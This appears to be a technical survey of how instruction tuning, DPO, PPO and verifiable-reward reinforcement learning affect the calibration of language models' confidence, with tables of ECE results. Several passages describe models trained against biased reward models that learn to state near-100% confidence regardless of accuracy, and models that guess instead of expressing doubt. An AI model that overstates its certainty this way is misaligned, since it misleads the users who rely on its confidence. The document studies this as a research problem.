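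Results were milder for software questions. In *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), every model tested was overconfident about programming knowledge, but accuracy rose with stated confidence, so the numbers could still help users choose which answers to check.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence in mathematics barely changed with difficulty, even after training meant to calibrate it. Qwen3 8B's success rate dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of problems to a harder one, but its average stated confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

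Michael and colleagues, Proskurina and colleagues, and Kim and Kang all tested in English. Their results don't show whether stated confidence also drops in languages with little training data, where models are much less accurate.

### Round numbers

Stated confidence also tends to fall on a few round values. In Dai and Wang's tests, three values made up most of each model's replies. Small base models in Zhang and colleagues' tests often answered 8 or 10 out of 10, while larger ones used more of the scale. Wang and colleagues used three open reasoning models to sample ten solutions to each problem in a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and confidence in wrong solutions clustered at the same high values as confidence in right ones.

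Rounding by itself does little harm, since rounding to the nearest five points changes a confidence by at most 2.5 points. On LifeEval, Claude Sonnet 4 gave rounded values 98.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.063, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rounded less than half the time. Using too few values is a larger problem. If a model gives 95% for four fifths of its answers and 90% for the rest, a developer who selects answers for review by confidence can send either a fifth of them or all of them. The reviewer would have to check every 95% answer to find the errors among them.

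Changing the prompt can spread out or raise a model's confidence numbers without making them more informative. Zhang and colleagues put a sentence of praise, criticism or nonsense before the question. All three raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Asking the model to base its number on its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

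## Separating instruction tuning from preference optimization

To find out which training stage damages calibration, researchers need copies of one model saved after each stage, all tested with the same questions, prompt and confidence measure. The questions should also differ from the tuning data, because good calibration on familiar material is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar tasks.

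Released checkpoints are also limited as evidence because each stage changes both the algorithm and the data. A jump in ECE after DPO could come from the DPO loss or from the particular pairs of replies used in training. The effect of each stage also depends on where the previous one left the model. If instruction tuning (SFT) leaves a model 95% confident and 60% accurate, its ECE is 0.35, and preference optimization can add at most 0.05 with accuracy unchanged. If SFT had left confidence at 65%, preference optimization could add up to 0.35.

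### Two instruction datasets and a small PPO run

Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B, from Meta's first Llama series, on two datasets. Alpaca contains 52,000 requests and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, from which the researchers took 11,000 single exchanges in English. They cut the datasets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three epochs, or passes through the data. With 11,000 examples and batches of 128, that is only about 260 weight updates.

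The models were tested on next-token prediction, names in Wikipedia passages and MMLU, all clearly different from the tuning data. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE on all three, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more than tuning on OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca's narrower range of content, because its responses formed dense clusters when plotted by meaning, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. The datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

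Calibration usually worsened with each epoch of instruction tuning. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA after one epoch, then quickly got worse. Testing only the first checkpoint would have made instruction tuning appear to improve calibration.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) harmed calibration less than full tuning did. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix in LLaMA 7B, the correction is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which reduces the number of weights to train from 16.8 million to 65,536. Zhu and colleagues corrected two such matrices in each of 32 layers, training about 4.2 million weights, or 0.06% of the model. Further epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001 with LoRA, but visibly worsened it with full tuning. The paper shows the other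 ECE values only as bars.

Next they applied PPO to the model tuned on Alpaca, and ECE barely changed over three epochs. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless to calibration. They trained the reward model on GPT-4's rankings of replies rather than human preferences, and ran PPO with batches of eight and replies of at most 128 tokens. They also used LoRA for PPO, which had limited the damage from instruction tuning in their tests. The Alpaca model's calibration was already poor before PPO began. The paper does not report how much PPO raised the reward, so the run may have changed the model very little.

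### AlpacaFarm and Zephyr

He and colleagues compared the training stages of two publicly released chat models on MMLU, without solved examples. The first came from AlpacaFarm, a research project that tuned the same LLaMA 7B on Alpaca-style data and then applied PPO with human preferences. The second was Zephyr, whose developers trained Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat conversations and then applied DPO.

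AlpacaFarm's confidence rose during both instruction tuning and preference optimization, while Mistral's stayed the same through SFT and then rose sharply with DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only post-trained model in the paper that kept its base model's calibration. Neither model learned much of the knowledge that MMLU tests during post-training, so learning the subjects does not explain the extra confidence.

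The jump after DPO also appears when models answer in their own words. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model and separately released SFT and DPO versions from the Zephyr project on open questions. They included five examples in the prompt and measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. Open questions have no answer letters, so a bias towards particular letters can't explain the result. But the two papers studied the same base model and nearly the same recipe, so they are not independent evidence about DPO in general.

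### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, consists of SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested the institute's three checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions with four options. Tan and colleagues tested the matching checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, using three measures of confidence. The table gives ECE after each stage:

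| Model and test | Confidence measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | Letter probability | 0.149 | 0.251 | 0.252 |
| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | Agreement among ten samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

For Llama, DPO added 0.103 to the ECE, and the last stage added almost nothing. The table doesn't include the base model, but Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.095 on MedMCQA for the base version of Llama 3 8B, the previous release. If Llama 3.1 started from a similar level, SFT added about 0.05, half as much as DPO.

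DPO seems to have mainly changed the scale of Llama's probabilities. Before correction, the Brier score rose from 0.237 after SFT to 0.282 after DPO. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature to each checkpoint using the base model, the scores were 0.213 and 0.212. Temperature scaling could not have brought the scores so close if DPO had made the model's confidence much less informative.

The calibration of OLMo 2's token probabilities got worse at every stage of post-training, but mostly during SFT. The paper plots the base model's calibration on its own answers but doesn't give the number, so a rough starting point is its ECE of 0.027 when scoring the final chat model's answers. From that baseline, SFT added 0.136, DPO 0.033 and RLVR 0.016, which makes SFT responsible for nearly three quarters of the total increase.

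The other two measures moved the opposite way. OLMo 2's stated confidence was better calibrated after DPO than after SFT, and better still after RLVR. Tan and colleagues suggest that stated confidence depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, which later stages improve. They don't report accuracy or average confidence for each stage, so the stated numbers may have moved closer to the model's overall accuracy without becoming more informative. The figures for agreement among samples need more caution because that score is a rescaled entropy, and its ECE depends on the rescaling.

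*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to recognize truth from the activations of OLMo 3's base, SFT, DPO and final versions. Post-training lowered the probes' error at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, regardless of the number of labeled examples. This fits the other evidence that a chat model's activations still contain information about truth, though it doesn't measure calibration.

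### The same data with different algorithms

Two experiments held the training task fixed and changed the algorithm. One was the word-matching experiment by He and colleagues, in which training a model's choice of letter made it overconfident on MMLU. Both SFT and DPO had this effect, but the version that used DPO on the choice alone was the most overconfident. Every run used LoRA, so LoRA does not always protect calibration.

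The other experiment, in *Know When You’re Wrong*, started from a finished chat model, Qwen3 4B, and trained it for 1,600 steps with SFT, DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO. The results are averages over seven tasks:

| | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.117 | 0.135 |
| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.785 | 0.809 |

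SFT removed most of the calibration error and improved the ranking of answers. The paper concludes that DPO and GRPO cause overconfidence, but both lowered ECE in this experiment. Higher accuracy can explain much of that drop. With DPO, the 3.1-point gain in accuracy could alone account for about two thirds of it. The experiment therefore shows that DPO and GRPO failed to correct a model that was already overconfident, which is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion than if they had made a calibrated model overconfident.

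The training data covered all seven test tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so the model could learn during SFT how often it was right on these tasks. This is consistent with the log-loss argument, which covers only material like the training data. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT on general conversations raised ECE on unrelated tests, so the test's resemblance to the tuning data may determine whether SFT helps or harms calibration.

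### Why the studies disagree

After preference optimization, token probabilities became more confident or worse calibrated in AlpacaFarm, Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, but not in the small PPO run on LLaMA 7B. Supervised fine-tuning had much less consistent effects. It caused no change in Mistral but most of the calibration loss in OLMo 2.

The tuning data probably explain part of this variation. Huang and colleagues also tuned Mistral 7B, but on Alpaca, and its average ECE across languages rose sharply. Zephyr's SFT stage, which used UltraChat, left the confidence of a Mistral 7B model unchanged on MMLU. The languages and training settings differed, but the base model alone can't explain the difference in results. Machine-written text can't explain it either, because a chat model also wrote the UltraChat conversations.

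More instruction data does not guarantee better calibration. Zhu and colleagues expected larger and more diverse datasets to reduce the harm to calibration. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an SFT set that combined existing datasets with new synthetic ones and was about 85 times the size of Zhu and colleagues' OpenAssistant sample. The model trained on this larger set still had an ECE of 0.163 on TriviaQA.

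The number of epochs also affects calibration, and not always in the same direction. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared the first and last epochs of SFT for six models, three datasets and 12 confidence measures. Calibration got worse in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those changes were statistically significant. The best-calibrated measure could also change from one epoch to the next. Results from a single SFT checkpoint and a single confidence measure are therefore weak evidence about instruction tuning as a whole.

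The disagreement over PPO is easier to narrow down, because AlpacaFarm and Zhu and colleagues used the same base model, similar instruction data and the same algorithm. The remaining differences include the source of the preferences, the strength of the PPO training and the use of LoRA. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu and colleagues report ECE, while He and colleagues emphasize AlpacaFarm's rising confidence. ECE need not rise with confidence if accuracy also improves.

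Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 use nearly the same recipe, yet DPO seems to have harmed calibration most in one and SFT in the other. The difference could come from the base models or from the tests, since one test uses the probability of an answer letter and the other uses the average probability over a written answer. A letter's probability depends mainly on which option the model favors. The average over a written answer also depends on wording, and SFT can make a model's wording more predictable without making the model more confident in the fact. Testing both models on both datasets would show whether the base model or the test explains the difference.

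Differences in prompts probably matter less for the DPO result, which appeared in Zephyr both with five examples and with none. The timing of the confidence measurement can matter more. Li and colleagues found the reasoning model's confidence misleading before it began reasoning, but the confidence was a useful signal once the reasoning was complete.

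## Why post-training concentrates probability

Instruction tuning and preference optimization can both leave a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. Instruction tuning can do this by changing the training data, even though it keeps the log loss that calibrates base models, while preference optimization changes the training objective itself.

### One demonstration per prompt

Log loss favors calibrated probabilities only where a model cannot tell the cases apart. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 1,000 tuning prompts, and the recorded answer is "yes" for 700 of them and "no" for 300. On the first pass through the data, the loss is lowest when the model assigns "yes" a probability of 70%.

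Each prompt usually has only one demonstration, and developers often repeat the data for several epochs. The model can then learn to recognize individual prompts by incidental wording and give each one its recorded answer with near certainty, which brings the training loss close to zero. Suppose demonstrators give one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, regardless of the prompt's wording. If the model gives a new prompt the answer it memorized for the most similar one, it will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. At 99% confidence, its loss on new prompts would be 1.94, compared with 0.61 for a calibrated model. A developer who chooses the number of epochs by the quality of the replies could miss this overconfidence.

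Memorization fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that calibration usually got worse with each epoch of tuning. But memorization takes repetition, so it does not adequately explain calibration that worsens within the first epoch.

### Answers the model already knows

The choice of tuning data can cause overconfidence without any memorization. A calibrated model that is 70% confident on each question in a large group of yes-or-no questions answers about 70% of them correctly. If the tuning set contains only the questions it already answers correctly, the model looks underconfident by 30 points on that set, and training with log loss pushes its confidence towards 100%. Its accuracy on the whole group is still only 70%, so the tuning has made it overconfident.

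Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested how the share of known questions in the training data affects calibration. They sampled a model's answers several times to sort OpenbookQA training questions into known and unknown, then tuned Llama 3 8B on six mixtures of equal size, from all unknown to all known. As the share of known questions grew, calibration got worse on OpenbookQA and on two tests the model had not been tuned on, ARC-Challenge and MathQA. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to harm calibration.

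With known questions, accuracy on OpenbookQA stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77 at step 600). The effect on calibration also appeared in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and in Llama 3 8B when the researchers tuned all its weights instead of using LoRA.

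The results for ordinary tuning on OpenbookQA show how calibration changes on other subjects. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it is overconfident throughout.

| Test of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 84.8% | 0.112 | 96% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 0.135 | 98% |
| MMLU, culture | 79.5% | 0.176 | 97% |
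| MMLU, business | 79.2% | 0.184 | 98% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 0.180 | 97% |
| MMLU, history | 77.6% | 0.192 | 97% |
| MMLU, psychology | 73.5% | 0.234 | 97% |

ECE is twice as high on psychology as on OpenbookQA, but the estimated confidence is almost the same. The model is worse calibrated on unfamiliar subjects because it makes more mistakes there at the same confidence. The same calculation gives an estimated confidence of 92% to 96% for Llama 2 13B on these tests, and 98% to 99% for Qwen2.5 7B.

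All these models were instruction-tuned before the experiment, so some of that confidence probably came from earlier training. Calibration also depends on more than the share of known data. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions from the original datasets, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenbookQA.

### The optimum of reward training with a KL penalty

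RLHF maximizes a reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with, called the reference model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the reference model's probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the standard objective for one prompt as

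J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best π, write r as β ln exp(r/β) and combine the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) ln(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))).

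Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Then J(π) equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π\*. The optimum therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Xiao and colleagues credit this result to Rafailov and colleagues, whose method, DPO, aims for the same optimum.

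Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model cannot tell which is right. On questions like this, the first is right 70% of the time. The reference model is calibrated and gives it 0.70. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the first answer earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3. Training multiplies the odds of the first answer, 7 to 3, by exp(0.4/β):

- At β = 1, the odds become 3.5 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.78.
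- At β = 0.1, the odds become 127 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.99.

The model in this example becomes overconfident even though the reward is perfectly accurate. A response earns the same reward whatever probability the model gave it, so nothing in the reward favors a probability of 0.70. Only the penalty keeps the model from always giving the first answer.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In real training runs, developers often stop before reaching the optimum, which leaves the probabilities less extreme than the formula predicts.

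### When one temperature can undo the change

If the reward is proportional to the reference model's own log-probability, r = c ln π_ref, the optimum becomes

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β).

For a choice between answer letters, this multiplies every logit by 1 + c/β. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1 + c/β restores the reference probabilities on every question. The temperature of 2.5 that worked for Anthropic's RLHF model would correspond to c = 1.5β.

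Such a reward could arise if raters shared the reference model's beliefs. Suppose the model assigns an answer a probability of 70%, and 70% of raters prefer it to the only alternative. Under the usual preference formula, the gap in reward is ln(7/3). At β = 1, training multiplies the original odds of 7 to 3 by another 7/3, which raises the probability to 84%. This counts the same evidence twice, once in the reference model and once in the reward. Sampling at a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds and returns the probability to 70%.

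For any other reward, no single temperature restores the probabilities exactly. A temperature T does so only if r(x,y) equals β(T − 1) ln π_ref(y|x), plus a number that may vary between questions but not between answers to the same question. A reward of 1 for right answers does not meet this condition, but it comes fairly close when the reference model is calibrated. The table extends the two-answer example at β = 0.1:

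| Chance that the first answer is right | Probability after training | Temperature that restores it | Probability at T = 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 6.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 5.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 4.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999994 | 3.1 | 0.93 |

A single temperature brings every probability within seven points of its original value. Rewarding correct answers could therefore have produced a result similar to Kadavath and colleagues', so their success with a single temperature does not show that the reward followed the reference model's log-probabilities.

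Rewards unrelated to the model's beliefs cause larger problems. If raters strongly prefer firm answers on one subject but are indifferent on another, the first subject needs a high temperature and the second needs no adjustment. That could produce the kind of variation that He and colleagues found in Llama-2-Chat 70B, where the best temperature ranged from 1.25 to 3.62 across tasks. A reward can also reverse the order of the answers. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward for the second is higher by 0.2, then at β = 0.1 the second answer's probability rises to 83%. Temperature scaling can't correct this because it never changes the order.

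### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

A reward model can also reward stated confidence directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. They added a request for a confidence score to the prompt and a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the response. The scores were either high (random numbers from 7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

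Leng and colleagues' main examples were ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a chat model. A DPO model can act as a reward model because β ln(π/π_ref) serves as its reward for a response. When the same response appeared with a high and a low confidence score, both models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, even if the response was the worse of the original pair. When the better response had the low confidence score and the worse one had the high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores. Leng and colleagues show the counts only in bar charts.

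The preference may not come from human raters. Datasets for training reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so these models were probably generalizing from other features of good responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a DPO model's score is poorly calibrated where the reference model's probability is small, which is a further reason to doubt the score on unusual text.

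A small bias in the reward can have a large effect. If stating a high confidence score gets 0.05 more reward than stating a low one, and β is 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of stating the high score by exp(5), or about 148. A model that stated each score half the time before training would then state the high one 99.3% of the time.

Leng and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In a second run, they kept the same reward model but added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when the models answered without reasoning first. The percentages in brackets are again estimates of average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE.

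| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 (98%) | 0.884 (99%) | 0.895 (100%) |
| SciQ | 0.093 (97%) | 0.068 (98%) | 0.096 (100%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 (93%) | 0.173 (94%) | 0.222 (100%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 (87%) | 0.425 (89%) | 0.548 (99%) |
| Object counting | 0.505 (99%) | 0.508 (100%) | 0.497 (100%) |
| MMLU, professional subjects | 0.431 (91%) | 0.408 (91%) | 0.495 (100%) |

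The paper concludes that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in this comparison it lowered ECE on four of the six tests, where accuracy rose more than estimated confidence did. The bias is much clearer in the second run, in which the reward model scored responses that contained confidence numbers. The model learned to state almost 100% confidence on every test, including object counting, where it was right half the time. AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the numbers no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

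For Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO raised ECE on five of the six tests, but by no more than 0.017. That run used a KL penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for Llama. A stronger penalty should limit the change, but the learning rate was also five times lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a model that virtually ignores minority preferences. If 51% of raters prefer a reply suggesting coffee to one suggesting tea, a model that maximizes reward without a KL penalty will suggest coffee every time. A KL penalty prevents this, but the reference model's imbalance then carries over to the trained model. With two responses and a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference model gives one response almost no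 probability, the raters' preference hardly matters.

That imbalance is also common between full responses. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities within each pair. One response often had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are responsible. If each token has a probability of 50%, a response ten tokens shorter is 1,024 times as likely. Exam answer letters are all one token long, so length cannot explain the imbalance between them.

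*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* extends the idea to calibration. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, training on a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l typically leads to

π(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) > P(raters prefer y_w to y_l).

The way developers collect preferences could plausibly concentrate probability on one response for pairs in the training data. DPO's loss on a pair is −ln σ(m), where m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. If 100 raters judge the same pair and 70 prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when the first response scores ln(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than the second. If only one rater judges the pair, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so the model can approach certainty about a choice on which other raters would have disagreed. The same can happen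 when a model is trained on one demonstration per prompt.

The paper then assumes that the collapse spreads from training pairs to unseen pairs, and from there to the options A, B, C and D, but the inequality implies neither step. The inequality also compares the model with raters' preferences, which are not the same as the chance of being right, since no fact makes coffee the correct suggestion. When every rater knows the right answer, the right-hand side is 100% and the inequality cannot hold, but a model trained on such pairs could still become overconfident on exam questions.

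### From dialogue to exam questions

All these mechanisms act on the tuning data, but He et al. found that confidence also rises on MMLU, where most questions are about topics absent from that data.

One possible reason is that the same weights produce the logits for conversation and for the answer letters on an exam. If the easiest way to lower the loss on dialogue is to scale up all logits, the model also becomes more confident in its exam answers, even if it learns nothing about the exam.

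The word-matching experiment by He and colleagues is evidence against the broadest version of this idea. Training the model to choose the right letter made it overconfident on MMLU, but training it on the format did not. So a model can become more certain about wording without becoming more certain about answers, although greater certainty about one kind of answer can carry over to another. Ordinary tuning data train wording and answers together, because a good demonstration is usually both correct and well phrased.

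He and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the supposed cause. Two other groups did the same:

- Wang and colleagues changed the share of known questions, and showed that it affects calibration on subjects outside the tuning data.
- Leng and colleagues replaced their reward model with one retrained to penalize confidence in poor responses, which lowered the ECE of stated confidence on all six tests compared with the second PPO run.

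The evidence for preference collapse is less direct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that further tuning on exam questions reduces overconfidence, but training on labeled questions could reduce it whatever caused it.

Tan and colleagues mention another possible cause, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had learned. Their linear map from chat-model to base-model activations recovered most of the information behind calibrated confidence, so most of it must have survived post-training. Forgetting could still explain part of the loss of calibration, since the map did not always match the base model.

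A variation on the word-matching task could test whether overconfidence spreads because the model can learn to predict the tuning answers with certainty. The matching option would be correct in a random 70% of cases, and each training step would use a new question to prevent memorization. Log loss would then be lowest at 70% confidence in the matching option. If the model still became overconfident on MMLU, the certainty of the training answers could not fully explain the overconfidence.

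## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a chain of reasoning, sometimes more than 10,000 tokens long, and then a final answer. A program checks only the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. The reward therefore doesn't depend on the reply's tone or stated confidence, whereas the score from a reward model in RLHF can.

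The usual algorithm is GRPO, which has the model write several solutions to each problem. It scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution scores 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every score is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

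### Why the reward ignores doubt

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favors the guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages overconfident guessing. If the model also states a percentage for its confidence, the reward is the same whether it says "5%" or "100%". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes this reward as carrying no signal about how confident the model should be. Training therefore doesn't favor saying "100%", but stated confidence can still drift as the weights change for other reasons.

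Training acts more directly on token probabilities. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, show that unless training also rewards variety, a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct solution. Their claim that every optimum has this form is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among ten correct solutions also earns the maximum reward every time. Certainty about a right answer does no harm on the training problems, but Ma and colleagues expect it to cause harm on new ones. A model's probabilities change gradually with its input, so the model stays nearly certain on similar problems, where its answer may be wrong.

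### Reasoning models and chat models

Tests of finished reasoning models have often found better calibration than this argument suggests. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked models to reason step by step, then give an answer and a percentage. They compared the chat versions of Qwen2.5 14B and 32B with two kinds of reasoning model:

- R1-Distill 14B and 32B learned by SFT from 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were long chains of reasoning. An intermediate version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote them.
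- DeepCoder 14B and Skywork-OR1 32B started from the R1-Distill models and went through reinforcement learning, DeepCoder on programming and Skywork on mathematics.

The table gives ECE, then AUROC, for the 32B models:

| Test | Chat | SFT reasoning | RL reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.752 / 0.695 | 0.240 / 0.813 | 0.183 / 0.928 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.411 / 0.603 | 0.217 / 0.798 | 0.174 / 0.790 |
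| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 0.446 / 0.644 | 0.352 / 0.659 | 0.298 / 0.665 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.472 / 0.556 | 0.152 / 0.777 | 0.074 / 0.876 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.623 / 0.615 | 0.702 / 0.611 | 0.624 / 0.615 |
| FreshQA (factual questions) | 0.438 / 0.732 | 0.483 / 0.769 | 0.442 / 0.789 |

On the four reasoning tests, ECE fell from the chat model to the SFT model and again to the RL model. AUROC rose at both steps, except for a small drop on GPQA from the SFT model to the RL model. Skywork's reinforcement learning did not cover science or logic puzzles. DeepCoder's results on GPQA were similar. Compared with R1-Distill 14B, its ECE was lower (0.225, down from 0.244) and its AUROC was higher (0.779, up from 0.737).

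Higher accuracy explains much of the fall in ECE. On GPQA, the three 32B models were right 39%, 63% and 64% of the time. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimated average confidence of 80%, 84% and 81%, so confidence hardly changed. The AIME results are better evidence that reinforcement learning helped. Skywork solved fewer problems than R1-Distill (51% against 66%), but its estimated confidence was about 20 points lower and its AUROC was higher.

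R1-Distill started from Qwen2.5's base model, so the first two columns compare two kinds of post-training, not successive stages of one model. Only the step from SFT to reinforcement learning continues from the same weights.

The results on factual tests fit the argument about guessing. On SimpleQA and FreshQA together, the 32B chat model declined to answer 2,492 questions, R1-Distill 76 and Skywork 63. On the questions that the chat model declined but R1-Distill attempted, R1-Distill was right only 3.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717. The drop in refusals came with SFT, before Skywork's reinforcement learning, but R1-Distill may have learned to guess from R1, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning. R1, which is much larger than R1-Distill, was better calibrated on SimpleQA than DeepSeek's chat model V3 (ECE of 0.324 against 0.515).

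Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reduced the effect of accuracy by including factual questions on which reasoning helps little. They compared six reasoning models with their chat counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 model-dataset combinations. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill 32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the chat version of Qwen2.5 32B, although their accuracy differed by only a point. The count of 33 may be slightly off, because the tables give the same figures for Qwen3's thinking mode and QwQ, a different model, on every test, and one set is probably a copying error.

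R1-Distill 32B was well calibrated on TriviaQA but very badly calibrated on SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues found that it rarely stated confidence below 55%. This mattered little on TriviaQA, where it was right 73% of the time, but on SimpleQA it was right only about 7% of the time. A model with that accuracy that never stated confidence below 55% would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.48.

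### Confidence before and after reasoning

After a model has reasoned its way to an answer, that answer's token probability no longer reflects how often the model would reach it. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a problem arrive at 12 and 40% at 15. Whichever answer a solution arrives at, the model then writes it with a token probability close to 100%, whereas repeated sampling would show the 60–40 split. Damani and colleagues give this as the reason answer probabilities were badly overconfident in a model they trained with RLVR.

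Stated confidence can become better calibrated as a model reasons. Yoon and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence before they began reasoning and again when stopped at ten points along their chains. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the chain went on, while the chat models' showed no consistent improvement. When the researchers edited R1-Distill 32B's chains to remove backtracking and alternative approaches, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150), and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734.

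Chat models also benefited from this style of reasoning. When GLM-4 32B, a chat model, was given three examples of it, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Its weights had not changed, so at least some of the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from how they reason rather than from the reward they were trained on.

Li and colleagues compared training methods more directly by training three copies of the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on the same mix of mathematics problems. They trained the first with SFT on correct solutions written by R1-Distill 32B and the second with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward. They trained the third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match R1-Distill's token probabilities on them.

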